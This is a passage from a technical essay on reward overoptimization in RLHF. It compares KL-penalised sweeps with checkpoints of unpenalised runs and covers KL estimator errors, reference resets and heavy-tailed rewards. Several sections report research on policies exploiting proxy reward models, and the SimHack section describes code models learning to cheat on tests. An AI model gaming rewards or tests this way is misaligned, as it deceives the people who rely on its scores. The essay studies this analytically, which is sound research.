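They also studied logistic regression on data that a straight boundary separates perfectly. The unpenalised problem then has no finite optimum, and both solutions grow forever while their directions converge. Under a common condition on the data, the distance between the paths shrinks to zero. Without that condition, the distance can grow without limit, though extremely slowly, as they show with a counterexample of just two data points.

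*Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) compares gradient descent on least squares with and without a ridge penalty. With the best penalty, prediction error falls steadily towards the best that ridge regression can achieve, so there is no reason to stop early. Without a penalty, the error falls and then rises, and even at the ideal stopping time it matches ridge regression only in degenerate cases. The analysis assumes that the true coefficients don't line up with the directions in which the data vary most or least. Under essentially the same assumption, the bound of 1.22 still limits how much worse early stopping can be than ridge regression.

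None of these bounds applies directly to a language model. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of responses, but training adjusts network weights, and expected reward is neither linear nor convex in the weights. The statistical results still show that an exact match is a special case and that two paths can differ noticeably even when training is noiseless and the problem is easy.

### What the derivation assumes

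The gradients have to be exact, meaning that each update takes every possible response into account. Real training uses only the responses it samples. In the worked example, a batch of 500 responses from the reference policy has about a 5% chance of containing even one template. Until one appears, the sampled responses provide no direct evidence that the template scores well.

The policy must also be able to set the probability of each response to each prompt freely. Gölz and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy can take the optimal distribution in every situation, independently of the others, and note that this assumption is common in the literature. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so raising one response's probability can change many others. The network may therefore be unable to match the exact tilted policy, which affects sweeps as well as single runs. Nika and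 colleagues prove that a version of the natural policy gradient converges quickly for a more restricted class of policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines the probabilities, but their main analysis assumes that the optimal policy belongs to that class.

In the ideal case, the penalised runs don't have to converge fully for the two methods to give the same curve. A penalised run comes within 5% of its final tilt at time 3/β, so halving β doubles the time needed. A run that stops sooner is still on the shared curve, but at a smaller tilt than its β implies. For example, if the run at β = 0.5 stops at time 2, its tilt is 1.26 and its gold reward is 0.45, better than the 0.35 it would have ended with. Its point would be misleading on a chart of gold reward against β, but correctly placed on a chart against KL distance. Incomplete convergence can make the two methods' curves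 differ only if the runs had already left the shared curve for some other reason.

Finally, the penalised objective must have a finite optimum, which requires finite scores. In a small example from Zhu and colleagues where this can fail, one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one with the third. The third has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly will score it infinitely far above the first. The tilted policy would then give only the third response at every β. Practitioners usually stop training a reward model after about one pass through the data, long before any score becomes infinite, but a single mistaken comparison can still leave a rare response with a very high score.

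### Heavy-tailed rewards

The optimum can also fail to exist when every score is finite, if extremely high scores are not rare enough. If the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, the sum Z is infinite at every β. There is then no tilted policy, and the penalised objective has no upper limit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference policy. Such a policy makes responses above some very high score slightly less rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a trillion of the reference policy's responses scores above a million. A policy that gives such responses once in 10,000 times gains about 100 units of average proxy reward, at a KL distance of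 less than 0.002 nats. The higher the chosen score, the less KL distance each unit of reward requires.

If gold reward is light-tailed, a policy change this small can barely affect it. Proxy reward then goes to infinity while gold reward stays at the level of the reference policy. A small KL distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a rise in proxy reward reflects any improvement.

In this situation, the two methods have no common curve, because a sweep run has no best policy to converge to and the formula for the unpenalised run fails for any t above zero. Kwa and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on the dynamics of training. They think a run is more likely to keep increasing both proxy reward and KL distance than to converge to one of the extreme policies close to the reference.

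They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails. They then searched for the strings this model would score highest. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These reward models don't seem to offer large gains in score at low KL divergence. They tested the scores rather than the errors in them, but light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely.

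But light tails don't rule out overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's gold reward grows without bound as β falls towards zero. An ideal sweep would then keep improving. Gold reward declines in the worked example because the error isn't independent of it, since the response with the largest error is also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues think the independence condition fails for real reward models too. If gold reward declines in a real sweep, the most likely reason under this theory is that the reward model makes its largest errors on bad responses.

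## Why does practical training leave the shared curve?

The final policy of a finished sweep run depends only on what the training maximises, provided the network can represent the best policy, whereas a checkpoint from the middle of a run also depends on the path training took. Most departures from the ideal therefore distort the checkpoint trajectory but affect a sweep only when its runs stop early. Errors in the penalty affect even finished sweep runs, because they change the policy those runs converge to. Limits on what the network can represent affect both methods.

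### Rare responses move slowly

The ideal run follows the natural gradient, but language model training normally uses the ordinary gradient, with an optimiser that rescales it for each weight. Suppose again that the policy has one free number per response, its logit θ(y), and that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Raising θ(y) by a tiny amount ε raises the probability of y by ε · π(y) · (1 − π(y)) and lowers that of every other response y′ by ε · π(y) · π(y′). The average reward J therefore rises by ε · π(y) · (r(y) − J), and the ordinary gradient moves each logit at the rate

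d/dt θ(y) = π(y) · ( r(y) − J )

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula. The natural gradient, as given in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), lacks the factor π(y), so it does not weight responses by how common they are.

In the worked example with plain, good, padded and template responses, the natural gradient initially pushes the template's logit almost five times as hard as the good answer's. The ordinary gradient pushes the good answer's logit about 400 times as hard as the template's, because only one response in 10,000 is a template.

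This slowness holds only on average. According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the update for a sampled response scales with 1 − π(y), so a rare response gets a nearly full-sized update whenever it appears in a batch. Most batches don't contain it, so the timing of the first few samples probably matters a lot, and two runs with identical settings may diverge early.

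In the worked example, the ordinary gradient follows a different path. When the unpenalised run reaches a KL distance of 1.11 nats, about 89% of its responses are good answers, its proxy reward is 0.90 and its gold reward is 0.89. The tilted policy at the same distance, where a sweep run with β = 0.5 would end, has a proxy reward of 1.05 and a gold reward of only 0.35. The trajectory therefore lies below the sweep on the chart of proxy reward against KL distance, and far above it on the chart of gold reward. Only the proxy result holds in general, because no policy at the same distance can have a higher proxy reward than the tilted policy. If the rare, high-scoring response had been excellent instead of bad, the trajectory would have had a lower gold reward too.

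A penalised run with the ordinary gradient still comes to rest at the tilted policy. Mei and colleagues proved that exact gradients with an entropy bonus, equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, approach the optimum exponentially fast. Without the bonus, the gap in reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. But the constants in these results can make convergence very slow. In one of their examples, with three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, training converged quickly when the best option started at 5% probability and the second best at 1%, but much more slowly when those starting probabilities were swapped. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems with many successive decisions in which the best action's logit keeps falling for a long time early in training while worse actions gain.

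With several prompts, the ordinary gradient also changes the policy faster on more frequent prompts. A checkpoint may therefore be strongly tilted on some prompts and hardly tilted on others, whereas a finished sweep run has the same tilt on all of them. All of this assumes a free logit for every response, so for language models it is a reason to expect the charts to differ, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

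### Drift that earns no reward

The formula for the penalised objective also shows how much a policy loses by being off the curve. Take any policy π and the tilted policy π_β at the same KL distance from the reference policy. The difference between their proxy rewards is

shortfall = β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

In the example above, the shortfall is 0.15 and β is 0.5, so the two policies are 0.3 nats apart.

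Part of such a shortfall can be wasted KL, which is drift from the reference policy that doesn't increase reward. Noisy gradients can cause it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, ran small experiments with 100 possible responses, including one in which the updates averaged exactly zero. KL distance still grew, apparently because the noise moved the policy at random. A correct KL penalty counteracts this drift because the drift increases the penalty without increasing reward. An unpenalised run lacks this correction, so its checkpoints should shift to the right on any chart with KL distance on the horizontal axis.

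Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. With larger values of β, the model reached the same training reward at a lower KL distance. This agrees with the penalty experiment of Gao and colleagues. These results suggest that the unpenalised checkpoints in both studies lay below the ceiling set by the tilted policies, but neither study measured that ceiling.

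Wasted KL can't fully explain what Gao and colleagues saw, though. If an unpenalised checkpoint were simply a tilted policy plus some useless drift, both of its rewards would match those of a tilted policy closer to the reference. The two methods would then agree on the chart of gold against proxy reward and disagree on both charts of reward against KL distance. Gao and colleagues instead found that the methods agreed on gold reward against KL distance, so the extra proxy reward of the penalised runs must have come at least partly from different behaviour.

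The way KL distance grew also suggests that random drift accounted for a fairly small part of it. Random steps would make KL distance grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, because it behaves like a squared distance. Steady movement in one direction would make it grow with the square of the number of steps, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues measured. Steady movement can still be wasteful if the updates consistently change something that doesn't affect the score.

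### Runs that stop before they finish

A sweep run that stops too soon, which is most likely at small β, is a checkpoint of a penalised run. In the ideal case it would still be on the shared curve, but under the ordinary gradient it can be badly misleading.

In the worked example with β = 0.5, plain and good answers come into balance within roughly 15 units of training time, and padded ones within a few hundred. The run then stays near a KL distance of 0.5 nats, with a gold reward of about 0.64. By a rough calculation, the templates need about 2,000 units to approach their final share of 11%, raising KL distance to 1.11 nats and lowering gold reward to 0.35. A researcher who saw reward and KL distance level off earlier would naturally conclude that the run had converged, and would plot a point with too small a KL distance and much too high a gold reward. A plateau is therefore only weak evidence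 of convergence when a rare, high-scoring response might still be gaining share.

In practice, researchers often choose a stopping point by the policy's quality. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) reports results after 100 PPO steps because the win rates of most configurations levelled off there. It compares its models with one from AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF research, whose developers had found the best performance between 20 and 80 steps and picked a checkpoint by its simulated win rate. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but applying it to each run of a sweep would select policies from before the decline in quality and hide the overoptimization the sweep was supposed to measure.

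### Learning rates and changing coefficients

Even if two policies have had enough training, one may be noisier than the other. In Tang and Munos's small experiments, penalised runs with a correct gradient and a constant learning rate approached the tilted policy but stopped short of it. The remaining distance shrank as the number of responses sampled per update rose from 4 to 64. Presumably the policy hovered around the optimum because each noisy update moved it away again.

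Smaller steps average out noise much as larger batches do, so a final policy whose learning rate has decayed to nearly zero should be closer to the ceiling than a mid-run checkpoint with the learning rate still high. By the shortfall formula, a policy that stays 2 nats from the tilted policy at β = 0.05 loses 0.1 units of proxy reward. This loss puts mid-run checkpoints below the curve and lowers the trajectory relative to the sweep on the chart of proxy reward against KL distance. The size of the effect is unknown for language models. A learning rate that decays too early can also stop a sweep run before it reaches its tilted policy, which leaves its point too far to the left on the chart.

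Some runs also change β during training. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the controller in the first paper to apply RLHF to language models. It raised β when the current KL distance exceeded a target, by 2% at each update if the distance was at least 20% over. Under the natural gradient, changing β would only make the policy speed up, slow down or back up along the shared curve, because the effective reward is a multiple of the original reward whatever β is. In ordinary training, though, the result may depend on the whole history of β, so a policy from such a run doesn't belong in a fixed-coefficient sweep.

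### PPO's clip

PPO's clip restrains each update even when β is zero, commonly to a change of about 20% in a token's probability per batch. These changes can still add up, and Sun and colleagues point out that the policy can exploit the reward model after enough updates.

A run can stay on the curve even if each step is restrained, as it does with the exact KL-penalised steps that Alvarez and colleagues studied. Those steps tilt the policy, raising a response's log-probability in proportion to its score, whereas PPO's clip sets the same maximum rise for a response that scores slightly above average and one that scores far above it. Where the clip takes effect, it therefore holds back the highest-scoring responses most. If the template in the worked example were a single token, and its probability could rise by at most 20% per batch, it would need at least 39 batches to grow from 0.01% to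 11% of responses, however high its score.

The trajectory should therefore fall below the ceiling on proxy reward. The effect on gold reward depends on what the clip limits. If the highest scores are also the most inflated, the clip might explain why PPO's implicit restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but that is a guess.

This distortion doesn't affect a finished sweep run. At the tilted policy, reward minus penalty is the same for every response, so every advantage is zero and the clip has no effect. Brown and colleagues found a close match between PPO and their algorithm, which fits this argument, although they used default settings tuned for PPO. The clip can still distort a sweep indirectly, by slowing its runs so much that they don't finish.

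Lambert describes 2026 methods that change clipping by ignoring the update for a token when the policy being trained has moved too far from the one that wrote the response. Some recipes, including those for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models, now have no KL penalty towards a reference policy. A researcher can chart checkpoints of a run that uses such a recipe, but would have to add a penalty to sweep β.

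### When β doesn't mean β

The penalty needs the gradient of KL distance, and a formula that estimates the distance correctly can still have the wrong gradient. Three formulas are common. With ℓ standing for log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], they are

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1

k1 and k3 equal the KL distance when averaged over responses from the current policy, but k2 does not. The training code can either subtract the value of any of the three from the reward as a plain number, or add its formula to the loss and differentiate it.

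Where the KL penalty is placed matters because KL distance depends on the policy in two ways: through the log-ratio of each response and through how often each response occurs. Differentiating the formula in the loss captures only the dependence through the log-ratio. For k1, that part of the gradient averages to zero because probabilities always add up to one, so the penalty contributes only noise. For k2, its average happens to equal the full gradient.

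*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Tang and Munos, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) agree on the results for the loss. The table treats each response as a single choice and assumes every update uses fresh responses.

| Form of the KL term | Average gradient | Where a run with coefficient β is heading |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | The tilted policy |
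| k2 in the loss | Correct | The tilted policy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | The same place as with β = 0, with more noise |
| k3 in the loss | That of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped | A different policy |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Often a collapse |

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of these forms by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable in several runs and otherwise similar to training with no penalty. Liu and colleagues also put k1 in the loss, with a smaller model, and their curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty, even at β = 0.5. A sweep with this error would be a set of unpenalised runs labelled with different coefficients,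 and any differences between its points would be noise.

The most important error is probably k3 in the loss, because training with it is stable and the error is easy to miss. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a separate network to predict the score, uses this form. As Tang and Munos show, the run then heads for

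π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The pull back towards the reference policy is too weak for responses that have become much more common. With the correct gradient, that pull grows with the log-ratio ℓ and has no upper limit. With k3 in the loss it is 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1.

In the worked example with β = 0.5, the correct penalty gives a policy with 11% templates at 1.11 nats, while the k3 loss gives one with 87% templates at 7.6 nats. Plotting against KL distance would remove most of that difference, but not all of it. The k3 loss needs β = 3 to end near 1.3 nats, where its policy has a proxy reward of 1.00 and a gold reward of −0.19, compared with 1.15 and 0.29 for the tilted policy at that distance. So this error moves the points of a sweep both along the curve and off it, in this example towards more overoptimization.

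The error may hardly matter close to the reference policy. Tang and Munos found that the k3 loss and the correct gradient gave a similar relation between reward and KL distance on the 8-billion-parameter model, which they attribute to the small distances involved. They found a clear difference when they trained a model to imitate another that was far from it at the start. Overoptimization studies often go far from the reference policy, so their results are more likely to depend on the form of the penalty. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward also gave better accuracy than k3 in the loss, but they had no gold and proxy reward to compare, so their experiments don't show the effect on overoptimization.

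Several smaller details also change what β means:

- AlpacaFarm's code replaces negative values of k1 with zero. Responses that have become rarer than under the reference policy then get no pull back. With β fixed at 0.02, Sun and colleagues measured win rates of 47.5% with this version, 46.7% with plain k1 and 49.0% with k3, all in the reward.
- A penalty added to the loss token by token leaves out the effect of each token on later ones. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient at best.
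- PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch, so the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Liu and colleagues show that k1 in the reward inherits PPO's correction for this, while penalties in the loss usually lack one. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), even k2 in the loss is then biased, though generally less than k1 or k3.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, makes log-probabilities irreproducible. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, disable it because it makes the KL penalty unreliable.

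Normalisation can have a larger effect than any of these. Liu and colleagues write that PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward and then normalise the result over the batch. Dividing both by the same number changes the speed of training but not the policy it leads to. GRPO divides only the reward, by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. In the units of the original reward, the penalty coefficient is then β times that standard deviation. A prompt whose responses differ in score by 0.1 gets ten times the tilt per unit of reward of one whose responses differ by 1, so small and possibly meaningless differences count for much more. The standard deviation also tends to shrink as the responses become more alike, which weakens the penalty during the run. The formulas therefore imply that a GRPO sweep at fixed β doesn't hold the trade-off between reward and drift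 fixed.

### One network for every prompt

In a real network, no response has a logit of its own. Every update changes weights that all responses to all prompts share, and the speed law becomes

d/dt θ(y) = Σ K(y, y′) · π(y′) · ( r(y′) − J )

where the sum runs over all responses y′, and K(y, y′) measures how much a weight change that raises the logit of y′ also raises that of y. With free logits, K is 1 when the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise. In a network, a rare response can rise quickly because common responses that resemble it are earning high scores. Sharing can therefore offset the slowness of rare responses, or make it worse, and the direction is hard to predict without measuring it.

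Training on one kind of prompt can greatly change behavior on another. Lambert cites a navigation experiment in which reinforcement learning with absolute directions, such as north and east, raised accuracy on a version with left and right from 80.8% to 91.8%. The skill was useful there, but a habit that the reward model overrates could spread in the same way. It would add to KL distance on prompts where it doesn't raise the reward, and a KL penalty can remove that extra distance only if the network can distinguish those prompts from the ones where the habit does raise it.

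This affects both methods, since a finished sweep run reaches only the best policy that the network can represent and training can find. The limits are tightest when researchers train relatively few parameters. Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 0.2% of the model's parameter count. Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate, and they suspect that low-rank adaptation itself restrains the policy. They didn't have the hardware to repeat the test while training all the weights. If they are right, reducing β in such a sweep eventually has little effect, and the points with the smallest penalties will cluster well short of the tilted policies they are supposed to represent.

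## What happens when the target is the same and only the route differs?

Two training procedures with the same optimum often produce different policies. The strongest recent evidence for this comes from reference resets, in which the researcher copies the current policy every R steps and measures the KL penalty from that copy instead of from the original reference policy. The penalty drops to zero at each reset, so the policy can drift again. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, introduced the technique to keep the penalty from dominating the reward.

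### Several short rounds or one long run

Suppose that each round between resets converges. A round at KL coefficient β then multiplies every probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales, like the exact KL-penalised steps that Alvarez and colleagues studied. After k rounds the policy is

π_k(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

This is the tilted policy for a single run at β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.06.

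In the ideal training described earlier, the rounds don't have to converge for the two routes to match. A round of length T adds (1 − exp(−βT))/β to the tilt, so k rounds add k times that amount. One run of length kT at β/k reaches the same tilt, (k/β)(1 − exp(−βT)). With equal total training, the two routes should therefore give the same policy, with the same proxy reward, gold reward and KL distance. If the results differ, real training has departed from the shared curve.

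### What resets did to summaries

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on summaries of Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, first to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy reward models, and later to judge the trained policies' summaries against human-written reference summaries. Instead of PPO, they used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. They made only one update per batch, so PPO's clip had no effect.

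| Model | Win rate before reinforcement learning | With a fixed β | With reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four models and not at all in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The table doesn't show the spread across random seeds, but earlier PPO runs with Pythia 1B on the same task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three seeds, so a gap of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

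A badly chosen β doesn't seem to explain the gap. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 in steps of 0.01 and, with resets, coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05. After five rounds, the values used with resets correspond to fixed values from 0.04 to 0.08, so the two grids cover similar ranges. On the chart of gold reward against KL distance from the initial policy, none of the fixed values matched the resets. Still, six values are too few to support the paper's claim that resets beat "all possible weights" of the penalty. For Pythia 2.8B, they tried only four values for each method.

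They also lowered β in stages while keeping the original reference policy. Round i used a coefficient of β/i, so it had the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This did noticeably better than a fixed β but worse than resets. Slower progress could explain some of that shortfall. In ideal training, when a staged run starts its fifth round, the penalty cancels four-fifths of the reward's effect, whereas a run with resets starts every round with none of it cancelled. Slower progress would explain a lower gold reward after the same number of steps, but not at the same KL distance.

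### Equal proxy reward, unequal gold reward

An appendix to the same paper tracks proxy and gold reward separately for a fixed β of 0.06 and for resets at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were roughly similar, as the algebra predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The timing is slightly mismatched, because a fixed β of 0.06 corresponds to five 200-step rounds, which end at step 1,000, and by step 1,200 the equivalent coefficient would be 0.05. This doesn't obviously account for a large difference in gold reward, although gold reward can fall steeply while proxy reward changes little.

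Two tilted policies with the same proxy reward are the same policy, so they can't differ in gold reward. If the proxy rewards really matched, at least one run had left the curve of tilted policies. Anyone tracking only the proxy reward would have concluded that the routes were equivalent.

This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 penalty experiment, in which the gold curves overlapped at equal KL distance and the proxy curves did not. The results don't contradict each other, because the 2022 experiment compared policies at equal KL distance and this one compared them at equal training steps. But it is hard to believe that gold reward depends only on KL distance as a general rule, since policies trained with resets had a higher gold reward at the same distance from the initial policy.

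### Are resets finding flatter optima?

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead training to flatter optima, where the proxy reward model is more accurate. An optimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely lower the expected proxy reward. To measure this, they perturbed the weights of each checkpoint in 32 random ways and recorded the largest drop in reward.

In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient jumped at the start of each round while the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model on the policy's current summaries. The next round then began with a more accurate reward model, although nobody had retrained it. So the policy was still changing usefully after its proxy reward stopped rising, whereas in the worked example the gold reward slowly declined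 during the plateau.

The theory behind this concerns pairs of similar responses that receive very different proxy scores. If true quality changes smoothly from one response to a similar one, a large gap between their scores must be partly error. A policy at a flat optimum should rarely produce such pairs. More precisely, suppose that two responses within distance δ can differ in true reward by at most Lδ, and call a pair sharp if it is that close but its proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces sharp pairs with probability P, the reward model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

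2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

where σ is the logistic function. The bound can be quite weak. With invented values of K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, it guarantees an excess loss of only 0.013, whereas guessing preferences at random gives a loss of 0.69.

The step from flat optima to few sharp pairs also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a normal distribution over them. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a reward model could have flat optima that are wrong.

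Penalising the size of the gradient, with neither resets nor a KL penalty, tests the explanation more directly. On chatbot prompts from AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, this method beat a tuned KL penalty at all three model sizes. But in a single-seed ablation on the summaries with Pythia 1B, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the fixed KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. Those runs may have been shorter, but if flatness were the main reason resets work, we would expect the gradient penalty to recover more of the gain.

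Resets did much less well on the chatbot task. Their win rates were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed KL penalty. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the middle size, resets did better in one of three comparisons. They stopped these runs early, based on the win rate during training, so the results are weak evidence of where finished runs end up. Still, the large advantage of resets may be specific to the summarisation task.

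Resets are also slow. In experiments lasting 1,500 steps, longer rounds gave more gold reward for a given KL distance, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute, so the researchers used rounds of 200.

### The form of the penalty may matter too

Part of the gap has a more mundane explanation. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, using a software library's standard estimate. For GRPO this estimate is usually k3, whose gradient is wrong far from the reference policy, so k rounds at β and one run at β/k no longer have the same optimum.

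Resets would reduce this error because they keep each round's drift small, and the k3 gradient is nearly correct close to the reference policy. In the worked example, the gold reward at about 1.3 nats was −0.19 for a finished k3 run and 0.29 for the tilted policy. A series of finished k3 rounds at β = 6 reaches that distance between the eighth and ninth rounds, with a gold reward of roughly 0.1. In this example, resets therefore bring the policy about halfway back to the shared curve, and flatness does not contribute to the improvement.

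How much this effect matters in a real model is unknown. An experiment with the correct penalty gradient would settle it, but the closest available is an earlier study that used PPO.

### Moving the reference under PPO

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Pythia 1B on the same summarisation task. They put the KL penalty in the reward, where its gradient is correct. Their main method retrains the reward model after every 100,000 sampled summaries, using the old preference pairs but giving more weight to summaries that the current policy is more likely to write. Retraining changes the proxy reward and therefore the target, so the method's success isn't evidence about the route.

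Two of their control experiments kept the original reward model:

| Training method | Reward model | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Original | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser restarted | Original | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved to the current policy | Original | 67.5% |
| Full method, three rounds | Retrained twice | 71.7% |

The technique in the third row is the same as reference resets. Moving the reference produced about two-thirds of the full method's gain without any change to the reward model. Restarting the network that predicts rewards, along with the optimiser's memory of past gradients, had almost no effect, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a fresh start alone.

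These results come from PPO itself, and the k3 error can't explain them. But each comes from a single seed, and all four methods used β = 0.05. Three rounds at that value have the same optimum as one run at about 0.017, so the run with the moving reference also had a weaker penalty overall. In a separate sweep, Ackermann and colleagues found that PPO with a fixed reference did better at 0.03 than at 0.05, but that no value of β matched the full method. Because the full method also used retrained reward models, the sweep doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed β could match a moving reference without them. The PPO results therefore suggest that the route matters, but they are weaker than the GRPO results at ruling out tuning as the explanation.

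### Same reward, different learning rate

Nobody can compute the tilted policy for a language model to measure how far a run is from it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) built a task small enough to make this possible. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems, always with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to the correct answer and to one designated wrong answer, and 0 to all other answers.

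The correct answer and the accepted wrong one have equal proxy reward, so tilting the policy toward higher reward can't change the ratio of their probabilities. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer made up 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over problems. In a perfectly converged sweep, this share would be 12.8% at every β.

Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and got a different result. The share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. It averaged 16.0% when all 64 problems had the same one, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The two cases differ because the problems share weights. Training on a problem where a given wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on other problems too, and training on a problem where it is rejected lowers it. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters,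 the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same accepted answer.

The learning rate alone could also change the outcome. When the same wrong answer was accepted everywhere, its share rose by an average of 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 60 points at 0.003. Runs at both rates earned almost the maximum proxy reward. Sampling noise did not cause the difference, because each update used the exact average over all possible answers.

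The result is clean but narrow because, unlike in most exploits of a learned reward model, the wrong answer here scores no higher than the right one. The route therefore has more influence than usual over which answer the policy learns. A KL penalty would also pull a finished run back towards the 12.8%, at least as far as the network could represent that policy. The experiment therefore shows that unpenalised checkpoints can be very far from the tilted policies, but it provides less evidence about penalised runs.

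The order of the training prompts can also matter. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to write code and could cheat on the tests. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step where at least half of the responses cheated. A better ordering of the same problems let them train for 96.6% longer before onset. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made cheating worse.

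Even runs with identical settings had quite different onsets. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset in five others, the estimate was off by 24% on average. But they measured onset in training steps, so a later onset could mean that the policy took a different path or only that it moved more slowly along the same one. Telling these apart would require plotting the runs against KL distance.

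### Checkpoints without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. In their lightly penalised runs, the win rate often peaked early and then declined.

That agrees with what we'd expect from PPO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the route. Each run went through the data once, so a checkpoint taken a quarter of the way through had been trained on only a quarter of the preference pairs. It differs from a final policy in both its training data and how far it has drifted.

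The optimum is less well defined for these methods. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which A beats B in one comparison, B beats A in another, and C is never compared. The DPO loss is equally low for a policy that splits its responses evenly between A and B and for one that always gives C. Even finished runs can therefore end at different policies depending on how they were trained. Finished PPO runs should depend less on the route, because their penalised objective has a single optimum.

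Ackermann and colleagues found that resets also barely affected DPO. Moving the reference raised or lowered the win rate by less than two points in each of the four models. They suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks for a policy to exploit. Results from these methods don't reliably predict how PPO responds to a change of route.

### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gold rewards at matched KL distances between the checkpoints of one long run and finished runs at many values of β. The sweep by Brown and colleagues has only final policies and no gold reward. The closest is probably the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, who followed five values of β with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the reward model to compare.

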